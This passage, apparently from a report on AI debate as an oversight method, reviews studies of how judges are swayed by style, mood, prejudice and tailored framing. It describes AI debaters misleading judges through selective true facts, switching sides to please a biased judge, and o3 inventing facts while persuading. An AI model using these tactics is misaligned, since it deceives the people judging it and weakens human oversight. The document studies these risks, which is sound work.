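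On average, the styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between how often judges chose a side when it used the style and how often they chose it when its opponent did, so moving the style from one side to the other would change about 17 verdicts in 100. Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant alone, and Liu and colleagues found no evidence that some styles were stronger than others.

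They tried each debate they generated on six AI judges and kept it only if the style won over at least one judge and put none off. Jargon or padding would therefore probably gain less than 8.6 points in an ordinary debate. The inflated figure may still be more useful for AI safety, because training also discards whatever fails to persuade the judge.

The opponent's speeches were the same as in the plain version, so the opponent never complained about the padding or pointed out the fallacy. Debate is supposed to give the other side a chance to do so. The experiment therefore measured how far style moves people when nobody objects to it, and an alert opponent might have won back some of those verdicts. The longer speeches also gave an additional reason for the accusation. A judge who gives that reason some weight isn't necessarily making a mistake, so part of the effect of length may have been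 ordinary persuasion.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, with the culprit's accuser speaking first in two stories and second in the other two. With only four stories, the gap could mean that two of the mysteries were easier. Either way, developers can guard against order effects by running each debate in both orders.

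The 8.6-point estimate depends only on which side judges chose and which side had the style, not on the stories' solutions, so somebody could run the same experiment on a question of value. In the hostel case, half the judges would read the argument about parking with the surnames in it, and half without. If the two groups refused permission at different rates, the surnames would be affecting verdicts, whatever the right decision was. This wouldn't prove the effect improper, since removing the four days' notice would probably change verdicts too. But the council would learn how many verdicts depended on the surnames, which nobody can learn by reading a transcript.

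### Bad moods in court

Some of the evidence on moods comes from real courts. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Eren and Mocan (2018) compared the sentences that Louisiana judges gave to young offenders with the results of Louisiana State University's (LSU) football team, which has an enormous following. Their data cover 9,234 first-time offenders and 209 judges in the football seasons from 1996 to 2012. They used betting odds to identify upset losses, games that LSU was expected to win but lost.

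In the working week after an upset loss, sentences were about 32 days longer, an increase of 6% on the average of 514 days. Neither surprise wins nor losses in games expected to be close had a significant effect. The increase was larger among judges whose first degree was from LSU. As a check, Eren and Mocan looked at unexpected results of other college teams and at LSU's games in the following week, and found no effect of either.

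The study is careful, but it rests on only 14 upset losses, after which judges passed 781 sentences. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 58 days, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. The losses also made no difference to whether judges chose custody or probation.

Black defendants bore most of the increase, although in other weeks sentences for black and white defendants did not differ in length. If this is right, the bad mood made judges harsher in general and also brought out a prejudice that otherwise had no visible effect on sentence length. In the hostel debate, then, commiserating about the match and listing the surnames might sway the verdict more together than either would alone.

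Nobody deliberately put the Louisiana judges in a bad mood, but a debater would have to do so, using only words. Experiments on disgust are a little closer to that, because researchers deliberately expose people to something disgusting, such as a bad smell, and then ask them to judge an unrelated moral offence. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) combined 50 of these studies, including unpublished ones. On average, disgust made people harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to put the average disgusted person above about 54% of the comparison group in severity. After a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate was −0.01, or essentially zero. Before the correction, the strongest effects came from tastes and smells, which a written debate doesn't involve.

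Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini (2025), in *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality*, disagree, putting the effect of temporary disgust at 0.30 standard deviations across 61 studies. They included only peer-reviewed work, which may have inflated the average, although they found little sign of publication bias when they tested for it. The results also varied greatly between studies, so I would not put much weight on any single average.

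The target of the disgust seems to have mattered more. Disgust directed at other people had a large effect on how harshly people judged others (0.68, twelve studies), while disgust with no particular target had none (−0.03, eight studies). The contrast weakened when Salvo and colleagues removed outlying studies, so it is only suggestive. If it holds, a debater would gain little by opening with something foul unrelated to the hostel, but a good deal by describing the workers as dirty. The judge's disgust would then no longer be an incidental mood, because it would come from the description of the people in the case. It would also be harder for the judge to discount, since it would feel like a response to the case.

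*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) is the best-known study in this area and also the most doubtful. It examined parole rulings in Israel, where two food breaks divided the judges' day into sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session, then returned to about 65% after the break (quoted in Collins, *Hungry judges*, 2011). Readers took this to mean that hungry or tired judges refuse parole.

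Critics replied that the cases did not come up in random order. The parole board tried to finish with one prison before each break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners won parole 15% of the time, against 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Favourable rulings also take longer, about seven minutes against five for refusals, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will tend to end the session with refusals. A simulation showed that rational judges could produce much the same pattern. Later research on early release found a similar but weaker decline, so tiredness may have some effect, but it is very unlikely to cut the chance of parole from 65% to almost zero.

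Eren and Mocan point out that tiredness can't explain their result, because the longer sentences began on the Monday after the game and continued all week. Making these judges wait a night would therefore not have been enough to correct for their mood. Adding more judges would not have helped much either, because the same defeat upset LSU supporters all over the state.

### Whether time to think helps

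Delay might also help by giving the judge time to notice whether an argument is any good. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (Paxton, Ungar and Greene, 2012), people read about consensual sex between an adult brother and sister, which most readers immediately condemn, together with either a strong or a weak argument that it was morally acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one only when people had additional time to reflect. If that were generally true, a short pause would make debate much safer, because a judge with a powerful first reaction could still tell good moral reasoning from bad.

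The finding has not held up. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications in which Czech students had either two minutes to think or no time. In the first, with 347 students, neither the quality of the argument nor the time to think made any difference. In the second, with 717 students, the strong argument was very slightly more persuasive than the weak one, and time to think did not change that. The effect may exist in some settings or populations, but developers shouldn't rely on it.

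The second replication should also worry supporters of debate, because debate needs judges who respond to the strength of arguments, and these students barely did, whether or not they had time. But the case was unusually emotional, and the students heard only one argument, with no reply. Judges might find it easier to compare two arguments than to assess one alone.

Another experiment in the 2012 paper had people solve puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, to make them more reflective. They were then more willing to accept harm for a better overall outcome. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a public record of replication attempts, lists two failed replications of the paper's findings, at least one of which concerned the puzzles. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined results from 14,003 people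 whom experimenters had hurried, distracted, tired out or encouraged to think in a particular way. These interventions had no significant overall effect on whether people would sacrifice one person to save several. So there is little support for the general idea that slow moral judgment gives different answers from fast judgment, let alone better ones.

How people use their time to think may matter more than how much time they have. In three experiments reported in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) found that people who thought about their reasons paid more attention to moral rules than people who answered intuitively or thought about their intuitions. This effect did not depend on how long they took. Thinking about reasons had no reliable effect on how much attention people paid to consequences.

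Making judges write down their reasons, as a developer might do in response to this, isn't neutral between values. If a rule against breaking promises conflicts with a plan that would help more people, judges who have to state reasons may favour the rule more often than other judges. Whether someone sees this as a correction or a new bias will depend on whether they think people usually give moral rules too little weight or too much. We also saw that when Huckleberry Finn was the judge, nearly all the reasons he could state supported the wrong side.

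### Why small differences between judges could matter

If a bias or mood shifts verdicts by a few points, training can make exploiting it a debater's habit. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. If they are right, debate should work well with judges above some threshold of ability and fail with judges below it.

They offer the threshold only as an intuition, but a hypothetical example shows how one could arise. Suppose that, out of every 100 judges, mentioning the surnames wins over 12 who would otherwise have approved the hostel. The opponent then replies that names have nothing to do with parking. Eight of the 12 change back, and five other judges, who had been going to refuse permission, are annoyed enough to vote for the hostel. The debater loses one verdict overall, so training will discourage it from mentioning surnames. If only two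 of those other judges are annoyed, the debater gains two verdicts and will learn to mention surnames whenever it can. A difference of three judges in 100 therefore determines whether appeals to prejudice disappear from the debates or become standard.

Real training would be less tidy, since rewards are noisy and debaters also learn to adjust their wording. Irving and Askell warn that the region between success and failure might be very wide, and that the threshold might differ from question to question. Such differences seem very likely when the questions involve values. A judge who objects to remarks about foreigners may enjoy remarks about heavy drinkers, which would put the judge above the threshold on the hostel question but below it on the liver question.

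Developers might be able to find or train better judges. Irving and Askell take encouragement from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting programme led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals. Brief training in probability was still improving people's forecasts a year or two later. Irving and Askell ask whether similar methods could produce "superjudges". But the project's organisers could choose which forecasters to keep by checking their predictions against events, and no later event will show who judged the hostel debate correctly. Irving and Askell suggest comparing judges with experts or with people given more time, but those people may share the judges' prejudices.

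### What the résumé experiment could measure

Irving and Askell's proposal to turn the résumé experiment into a debate partly avoids this problem. Most people agree that an employer's decision to call back a candidate shouldn't depend on whether the candidate's name sounds White or African American, even though nobody knows whether a particular candidate ought to get a call. They call this a partial source of truth, and it is enough to measure one kind of error, verdicts that change with the name.

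In the experiment, some judges might decide which applicants to call back without hearing a debate, using résumés that are identical except for the name. Other judges would decide after one, two or three exchanges between debaters. The researchers would record the gap in call-back rates for each group. With more exchanges, the gap should shrink if debate corrects the bias and grow if debate amplifies it. The researchers could measure this without deciding which candidates deserved a call.

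There are two difficulties. First, as Irving and Askell acknowledge, the employers in the original study did not know they were taking part in one. People judging a debate about hiring would know, and would probably take more care to be fair. Second, a clever debater would avoid mentioning the name and could instead express doubts about "communication skills", mainly for candidates with African American names. The doubt might look reasonable unless it was compared with the debate about the identical candidate with the other name, which neither the judge nor the opponent would have seen.

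Organisers could fix this by showing the opponent both transcripts. The opponent could then quote what the debater had said about the same qualifications under a different name. This would be stronger than the reversed case discussed earlier, because the judge would not have to imagine how the debater would have argued. It would also work for the liver and hostel cases, as long as people agreed beforehand which details should make no difference. They would readily agree about names, but less readily about nationality if some thought a town should put its own residents first.

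### Judges who already believe something

The largest test of debate on judges with strong prior beliefs concerns facts about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who held mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, two AI debaters argued about a claim, and another 448 sessions used consultancy. Judges answered before each session and again after three rounds in which they could ask questions.

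| Judges | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges finished about 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, and the second figure was not statistically significant. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, but the advantage was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued against a correct answer that a mainstream judge had given, the judge abandoned it about 60% of the time.

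Debate therefore helped largely by protecting judges from a persuasive adviser who was wrong. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. Debate was less effective at changing firm convictions. Judges who began at least 70% sure of a wrong answer ended with the right one in only a third of debates, compared with 61.5% for judges whose confidence was 40% or less.

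The study is a gentler test than it sounds, for two reasons. Before the debates, the sceptics were only about two points less accurate than the mainstream judges, so their general views had hardly affected their answers to these claims. The debaters also argued with restraint. When Rahman and colleagues had AI models classify the methods of persuasion, the most common was conflicting evidence, which appeared in about two thirds of debates. Flattery, stories and appeals to empathy were rare. The debaters had not trained against the judges, so they had no chance to learn what else might work.

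The factual parts of a debate about values should benefit in the same way. If the town's judge overestimates the traffic that sixty workers would produce, an opponent with a traffic survey can correct the figure, much as the debaters corrected claims about masks. A second speaker should also help when a persuasive adviser attacks one of the judge's considered values. A judge who believes in consulting neighbours might give up that belief after talking to the adviser alone, but keep it if someone else is there to defend it.

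Some of the distrust of foreigners may rest on false beliefs, about crime for instance, which a debater could correct with evidence. But people sometimes give up the belief and keep the distrust, and no scientific paper shows how much a stranger's interests ought to count. No one could fill in the table above for a question of value, either. If judges who care most about the neighbours and judges who care most about the workers both moved seven points towards approving the hostel, we couldn't tell from the shift whether they had learned something from each other's arguments or the debater for the hostel had found an appeal that works on everybody.

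Rahman and colleagues also tried AI judges that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs. When the debaters knew nothing about the imitated person, these judges were right 77.3% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. But across the debates they agreed with the people they were imitating only 66.1% of the time, no more than an ordinary AI judge did. This hardly matters for a claim about masks, where being right is more important than resembling a particular person, but it would be a serious failure if the judge had to decide what that person should choose given their own values.

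### How persuadable a judge should be

Courts often decide cases on which competent judges disagree, and some people want AI models to help. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, look for a way to evaluate such models without an answer key. They took 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose AI models of differing skill to write arguments for both sides, and had other models decide the cases. A judging model is persuadable if its decision changes when a stronger advocate replaces a weaker one.

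Suttle and Lillis think a judge can be too hard or too easy to persuade. A judge who can't be moved by any argument gives nobody a fair hearing, and one who always agrees with the more skilful advocate isn't really deciding the case. This seems right for debates about values too. The distrustful judge would score as firm for refusing the hostel permission whatever anyone says, but so would a judge whose settled belief in fair treatment survives every trick.

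A high score is just as ambiguous, because skilful advocates often have better arguments as well as better prose. Suttle and Lillis therefore study legal content separately from rhetorical form. They also vary the order of the arguments and compare the models' responses with human experts' ratings of the arguments. Debate organisers could also separate content from form by having a neutral model rewrite both sides' speeches in plain words for a second judge. If an argument succeeds only in its original wording, the wording is probably the reason. This test would catch the effect of jargon and padding, but not of the surnames, which a faithful rewrite would keep. It might also be unfair to a speech that helps the judge imagine somebody's suffering, since a vivid description can convey something true that a plain one leaves out.

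In earlier research, larger models and models that reason at length were harder to persuade, and models were easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones. An AI judge that performs well on mathematics could therefore be much easier to persuade on a moral dilemma. Developers should test it on such dilemmas before using it to judge them.

### Naming the bias aloud

The natural remedy within a debate is for the opponent to point out the bias to the judge. The detective experiment offers some indirect support for this. After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed a bias and on which side. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, the 88 people (about 30%) who correctly named the side had chosen it 48% of the time, while the rest had chosen the biased side 63% of the time.

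Noticing the style may have protected these judges. But they were asked about it only after giving their verdicts, and those who had already decided that a debater was wrong may have been more willing to call that debater biased. Only 11% could identify the style, so judges can't be expected to name such styles unaided. An experiment in which the opponent names the style in half the debates would better test whether noticing it protects judges.

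Naming a bias can also make a judge overcorrect. In half of the manipulated debates, the debater accusing the real culprit was the one using jargon. A judge who voted against jargon on principle would have blamed an innocent person in every one of those. The judge should instead ignore the jargon and assess the rest of the case. In the hostel debate, that means disregarding the surnames but still considering whether four days was enough notice.

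General warnings do less than specific ones. Liu and colleagues cite research that found people needed more help separating persuasive presentation from sound reasoning than they got from AI-generated labels, general warnings or information about sources. The opponent therefore needs to be specific, though some judges will still approve of the surnames.

### Rubrics, instructions and exclusion

Liu and colleagues propose that judges should rate each side's evidence, logic and replies to objections before choosing a winner, as judges in competitive debating do. They have not tested this, but they mention that checklists have made courtroom judges' decisions more uniform. More uniform decisions are fairer in one respect, since the result depends less on who is judging, but they need not be better, because a mistake in the checklist will lead every judge who uses it to make the same mistake.

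A rubric for a question of value has to list what counts. Suppose the town's rubric has lines for traffic, noise and the views of neighbours, but none for the workers' need for somewhere to live. The rubric would make the surnames harder to use, because it has no line for them, but it would also prevent judges from giving the workers' need proper weight. At least that omission would be in writing, so people could object to it before the debate started, which they can't do with a judge's unstated preference.

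A less demanding rubric would let judges apply their own values and require them only to record which value decided the verdict and which facts connected it to the answer. Judges moved by the four days' notice could do this easily. Those moved by the surnames would have to admit it or make up a reason about parking, and some would certainly make one up. The made-up reason would still be useful, because the other debater could ask why parking had not mattered in the last application.

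Instructions to judges have similar limits. Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts in the detective experiment, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, against 46% for the rest. But people who have spotted the decisive clue will naturally mention it, and telling others to look for clues may not help them find it. Liu and colleagues recommend testing an instruction to concentrate on physical evidence before relying on it. In a value debate, which has no physical evidence, telling judges to stick to hard evidence could lead them to favour whatever is easiest to count, such as parking spaces.

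Judges need to know what they are deciding. Suttle and Lillis distinguish a court, which has to settle the question itself, from a debate judge, who compares the arguments. A judge told to reward the better debater may have to give the win to a conclusion they think is wrong, while one told to answer the question may ignore the debate and vote for what they already believed. Developers could ask for both judgments and also record the judge's opinion before the debate. They could then see when a judge praises one side's arguments without changing their opinion. That judge might be holding to a considered value despite the arguments, or to a prejudice that the arguments never addressed.

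When people agree that something is irrelevant, keeping it from the judge is safer than asking the judge to ignore it. Word limits controlled the critics who won by writing at length, without relying on the judge's self-control. A clerk could likewise replace the workers' surnames with numbers and cut the remarks about football before the judge saw the transcript. The clerk would have more trouble with a phrase like "the character of the neighbourhood", because one resident uses it to mean building heights and another uses it to mean the people who live there.

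## Facts, positions and framings chosen to suit a known judge

A debater who knows what the judge values can mislead the judge using only true, relevant statements that appeal to the judge's considered values. A clerk who cut the surnames and the football from the hostel debate would leave all such statements in.

### Three policies

Suppose a government asks a judge to choose one of three policies for the development of AI language models. The judge cares equally about speed of development, safety and public trust. A policy gains a point for each of these that it improves and loses a point for each that it harms. Policy A improves speed. Policy B improves speed and trust. Policy C improves trust but harms safety. They have no other effects, so B should get two points, A one and C none.

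At the start, the judge knows only that C adds trust, and counts everything unknown as zero, so C is ahead. The debater for A then mentions that A adds speed and that C reduces safety, and the judge switches to A, although a judge who knew all the facts would pick B.

| What the judge knows | A | B | C | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C adds trust | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A adds speed and C costs safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
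| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

If the debater had mentioned only A's speed, A and C would have tied at one point, and mentioning only C's effect on safety would have left all three policies at zero. Mentioning both of B's advantages would have lost the debate. The debater used selective disclosure, which means stating only the true facts that lead the judge to the conclusion the debater wants.

Both of the debater's statements are true, both matter to the judge, and the judge gains by moving from C to A. But the statements show only that A is better than C, and the judge also needed to know whether A is better than B. The debater didn't mention B, so the judge scored it as zero. The debater never claimed that B was worthless, so nobody can accuse it of lying.

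A more careful judge would ask what B does, which is easy here because the judge knows that B exists and which three effects to ask about. It is much harder to ask about an effect the judge has never thought of, such as A putting every small developer out of business.

### When one reply is enough

If the opponent is free to argue for B, it only needs to say that B adds speed and trust. B then has two points, and no true statement can give A as many. The opponent doesn't have to accuse anyone of manipulation or explain what was wrong with the first speech. A debater who expects this reply would do better to argue for B from the start, which is how Irving and colleagues hoped debate would work.

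The opponent may never reply this way if the organisers have assigned it to defend C. Facts about B don't help the case for C, so the opponent has no reason to mention B, and the judge correctly decides that A is better than C. The verdict does harm if the government later takes it to mean that A is the best policy available. Organisers can prevent this by letting each debater propose its own answer.

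The opponent must also know the facts about B, and the judge must believe them. If the first debater denies that B would increase trust and the judge can't check, the judge may ignore that advantage, which leaves A and B tied. The opponent needs a turn after the selective speech, too. In some debates run by Carro and colleagues, the second debater saw the first one's argument before replying in each round. In these debates, the AI judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models.

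Most real policies have far more than three effects. Suppose A has sixty small advantages and B has eighty, and each debater has time to mention ten, so the judge sees a tie. The debater for B can say that B has twenty more, but the judge would have to go through both lists to check. A single reply works well when a few facts decide the matter, but is much less reliable when the answer depends on adding up many small ones.

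### Persuasion with nobody to reply

The example follows the design of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, in which Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well people and an AI model choose facts to suit a listener. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others know and want. In their game, a persuader with no opponent tries to make a target choose one of three proposals on a subject such as AI policy, ocean energy or school meals. Each proposal has three effects. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them. Two of those four facts would win the target over, and the other two would lead the target to choose the third proposal.

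A persuader who picked facts at random would rarely win. With *n* random picks from the nine facts, repeats allowed, the chance of revealing both useful facts and neither harmful one is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts. The bracket is the chance of then picking both useful facts from the other seven. The product peaks at about 7.5%, with six picks.

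In the first experiment, the target was a bot with assigned values. It always chose the best proposal given what it knew, believed every fact it heard, and answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. The researchers either showed the persuader the bot's values and knowledge or hid them. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, succeeded 65% of the time when it was shown this information and 6% when it was not. People succeeded 22% of the time with the information and 29% without it. Each figure comes from about 200 games.

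When the bot's values were hidden, people asked it 6.1 questions per game about what it knew or wanted and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts. The facts o3 revealed probably often included one that helped the third proposal. o3 chose facts well when it could see a listener's values, but it was poor at finding those values out.

A trained debater would usually have this information in some form, because its training rewards whatever has won over the judge before. Hiding the judge's profile might still look like a cheap precaution. But much stronger models have since replaced o3, so developers should not expect a current model to succeed only 6% of the time. Hiding the target's values also gave much less protection when the targets were people:

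| Target in the experiments of Moore and colleagues | o3, values shown | o3, values hidden | People, values shown | People, values hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own values | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

In the second experiment, human targets role-played assigned values. o3 did significantly better than human persuaders when it could see those values, but not when it couldn't. The researchers then worked out what the bot would have chosen after the same conversations. When the values were hidden, o3's messages won over people in 51% of games but would have won over the bot in only 2%. So o3 was not usually winning by finding the right two facts. People volunteered what they wanted, and they could break a tie between two proposals in the persuader's favor, whereas the bot always kept its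 earlier choice.

Like the judge who moved from C to A, these targets could gain from the conversation and still miss the best option. They almost never made a worse choice than the bot would have made, and in 19% of games they made a better one. But they earned a dollar each time they chose the best proposal for their assigned values, and their average bonus was nine cents, which suggests that they seldom found it.

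The third experiment is closest to a debate about values, because the targets acted on their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. When o3 could see the survey results, it succeeded in 17 of 18 games (94%). Moore and colleagues had excluded another 65 games in that condition because the target's choice before the conversation was not the one their survey answers implied. Across the whole experiment, they excluded 224 of the 370 completed games for this reason. With those games included, o3 still did better than human persuaders when both could see the target's values, but the difference between o3 with and without that information was no longer significant.

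Some of the mismatch in the excluded games must come from mistakes or inattention, because in the second experiment the targets could see their assigned values on the screen and about half of their first choices still didn't fit those values. Even so, the survey was a poor guide to what people would choose. A debater who relies on a similar survey to profile a judge may appeal to values that the judge doesn't act on.

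o3 also made up facts. In the sample conversations, it told one target that 2% of an ocean-energy project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp and coral, and told another that school dietitians had helped draft a menu. The game had supplied neither detail, and an opponent who had read the proposals could have objected to both.

Moore and colleagues think that persuaders in the third experiment also changed how much the targets cared about each effect. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) offers some evidence that conversation can do this. Of 176 liberals who explained their views before and after talking to a chatbot, 40% appealed to new or different values the second time, 39% kept to their original ones, and 21% became more opposed to the chatbot's values. Some of this may be chance, since people don't always mention the same things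 when they explain themselves twice. But if a debater can change what the judge cares about, the verdict may depend on a value the judge did not hold when the debate began. Organisers who want a verdict based on existing values should record the judge's values before the debate begins.

### Choosing the side the judge will like

A debater that chooses its own answer can also pick the one the judge already favours. Carro and colleagues tested this on the 145 questions they used to measure the judge's consistency. They first established which side each of four AI models took by asking every question five times and then rewording it. They kept only the questions on which every model's answer stayed the same after the rewording. They then asked a model which side it wanted to defend before a judge whose description they had written to conflict with the model's own answer. In one case, the model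 had put doing one's duty above retribution, so they described the judge as vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice.

The models often switched to the side that such a judge would favour. They rarely switched when the question didn't describe the judge, and the difference was highly significant in both debate and consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they would face no opponent, while o3 and GPT-4o switched more often in debate.

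The vindictive judge was fictional, and the verdicts came from another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers had told to stay objective and not to play any character. The experiment therefore shows which side debaters choose when they expect a biased judge, but not whether that choice would persuade one. The researchers also told the debaters that their goal was to convince the judge and win, so switching sides was a sensible way to follow their instructions.

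Switching sides may make a model less persuasive if the description of the judge is wrong. With the objective judge, models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had originally taken. Yet when GPT-5 compared individual arguments, it rated those against the model's original side as clearer, more relevant and better supported. A judge therefore can't expect to spot a debater that has switched sides by looking for poor arguments.

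An adviser does nothing wrong by changing its answer to suit a judge who is choosing a holiday. But if the question is whether vigilante justice is right, the adviser shouldn't change its answer just because the judge is a vigilante, since it has learned only what the judge thinks.

If both debaters know that the judge is vindictive and can choose their answers, both may argue for revenge, leaving nobody to make the kind of reply that rescued policy B. Carro and colleagues avoided this by assigning the other side to the second debater. Organisers could instead reveal the judge's description only after the debaters have chosen their answers, so that they could use it to explain their answers but not to pick them. This would help less once training had taught the debaters what most judges like.

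### The same conclusion from a different value

Once a debater has an answer, it can still choose which value to argue from. Psychologists use the term "moral reframing" for defending a position by appealing to the audience's values instead of those its supporters usually stress. Much of the research uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. American liberals mostly stress care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five more equally.

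People seldom reframe their arguments for an audience without prompting. For *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer asked 93 liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and offered successful writers a chance to win $50. Most of the arguments (74%) appealed to typically liberal concerns, such as equal rights, and only 9% appealed to concerns conservatives stress more. About a third contradicted conservative values. In further studies, arguments the researchers had reframed for the audience were typically more persuasive.

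Later results are mixed. In *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, Voelkel and Feinberg tested reframed arguments about the two main candidates in the 2016 US presidential election. They found some effect, but in the second of their two studies the predicted pattern was only marginally significant on one of the three measures and not significant on the other two.

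Jansson and Strimling (2025) ran a more direct test in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*. They asked Americans to rate nine moral and political positions on a scale from −100 to 100, and again about a week later. Just before the second rating, some people read short arguments from care or fairness, others read arguments from loyalty, authority or purity, and a control group read none. The analysis covers 375 people who passed attention checks. Compared with the control group, conservatives moved about nine points towards the positions after arguments from care or fairness, and eight points after arguments from loyalty, authority or purity. Liberals also moved about nine points after arguments from care or fairness, but arguments from loyalty, authority or purity had no significant effect on them.

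These shifts are small on a 200-point scale, as might be expected from a few sentences. Conservatives responded no more to arguments from loyalty, authority and purity than to arguments from care and fairness. Knowing the audience therefore helped mainly by ruling out arguments from values it lacked. A debater who knew nothing about the judge could have done about as well by always arguing from care and fairness.

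Debaters have several turns, so they can adjust to a judge or opponent during the debate. In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) looked for this on ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any comment that changes it. An AI model labelled which of 19 values each person endorsed or opposed in conversations from 2013 to 2015. Commenters were more likely to succeed if the values they expressed over the whole conversation were close to the poster's. The odds of success were about a third lower with each additional standard deviation of distance. Distance in the first exchange made no significant difference.

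Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh take this as a sign that successful commenters gradually stress what the poster cares about. But their measure covers everything both people wrote, so it doesn't show which of them moved toward the other. A poster who was already changing their mind might have begun to use the commenter's values. Successful conversations were also longer, and the researchers did not adjust for length because they think it may be part of how alignment develops.

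Another of their results counts against the suspicion that people succeed by pretending to hold values they don't. Successful commenters did not depart significantly further than unsuccessful ones from the values they expressed elsewhere on the forum. Commenters also did slightly better with posters whose values were already close to their own. This is less reassuring about AI debaters, which may have no usual values to depart from.

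### How much tailoring adds

AI systems can rewrite a speech for each judge at almost no cost. *The Moral Debater* (2022) describes an early system that generated arguments on ten controversial topics for liberal and conservative audiences. There is still no agreement on how much such tailoring adds to an argument's persuasiveness.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) calls the role of personalization decisive. It cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than human debaters without the data, a difference that includes any other advantage GPT-4 had over the humans. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also mentions GPT-4's success against human debaters, but adds that in large studies, tailored messages did little better than a strong general one. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment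 in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites research in which political advertisements were more persuasive when AI models matched them to people's personalities, though the effect on each person was small.

Tailoring can also fail. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of appeals for charitable donations. Personalised appeals raised more money than general ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worst in both. A debater with a mistaken profile of the judge might therefore do worse than one with no profile.

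On this evidence, tailoring usually adds little to a good general argument. But the evidence is thin, since most experiments on AI persuasion use the same message for everyone, as *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. A debater in training would also have an advantage over a chatbot with a questionnaire, because it would have learned from thousands of verdicts which appeals work on its judge, whether or not they match anything in a list of moral concerns.

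The judge may be an AI model. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one model spend ten rounds trying to change another's answer to a moral dilemma or a question about safety. GPT-5 changed its answer 72.7% of the time when the persuader relied on information, and 60.8% when it appealed to values. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 27.2% and 22.8%. DeepSeek V3.1 was slightly more responsive to values than to information, and so was GPT-5 when the researchers measured how strongly it agreed instead of which of two answers it chose. An AI judge may not respond to appeals to values as people or other models do, so developers should test the one they plan to use.

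### Translation or pandering

People who recommend moral reframing tend to see it as a kind of translation. If a policy has five good reasons behind it and the judge cares about one of them, a debater who gives that reason is explaining the policy well. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) studied an educational application that prepares people to reframe their arguments, and they describe reframing as a way to make arguments more empathetic and more effective. As in Rawls's reasoning from conjecture, speakers can appeal to values they don't share, as long as the listener knows they don't share them.

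A less flattering description is that the speaker is pandering and will say whatever pleases the audience. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* cites research suggesting that reframed messages work partly because they fit readers' values and partly because they seem to come from the readers' own side. The fit may give readers a reason to agree, but thinking the speaker is on their side does not. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh also warn that arguing from a person's own values may lower their resistance in a way that bypasses critical reflection.

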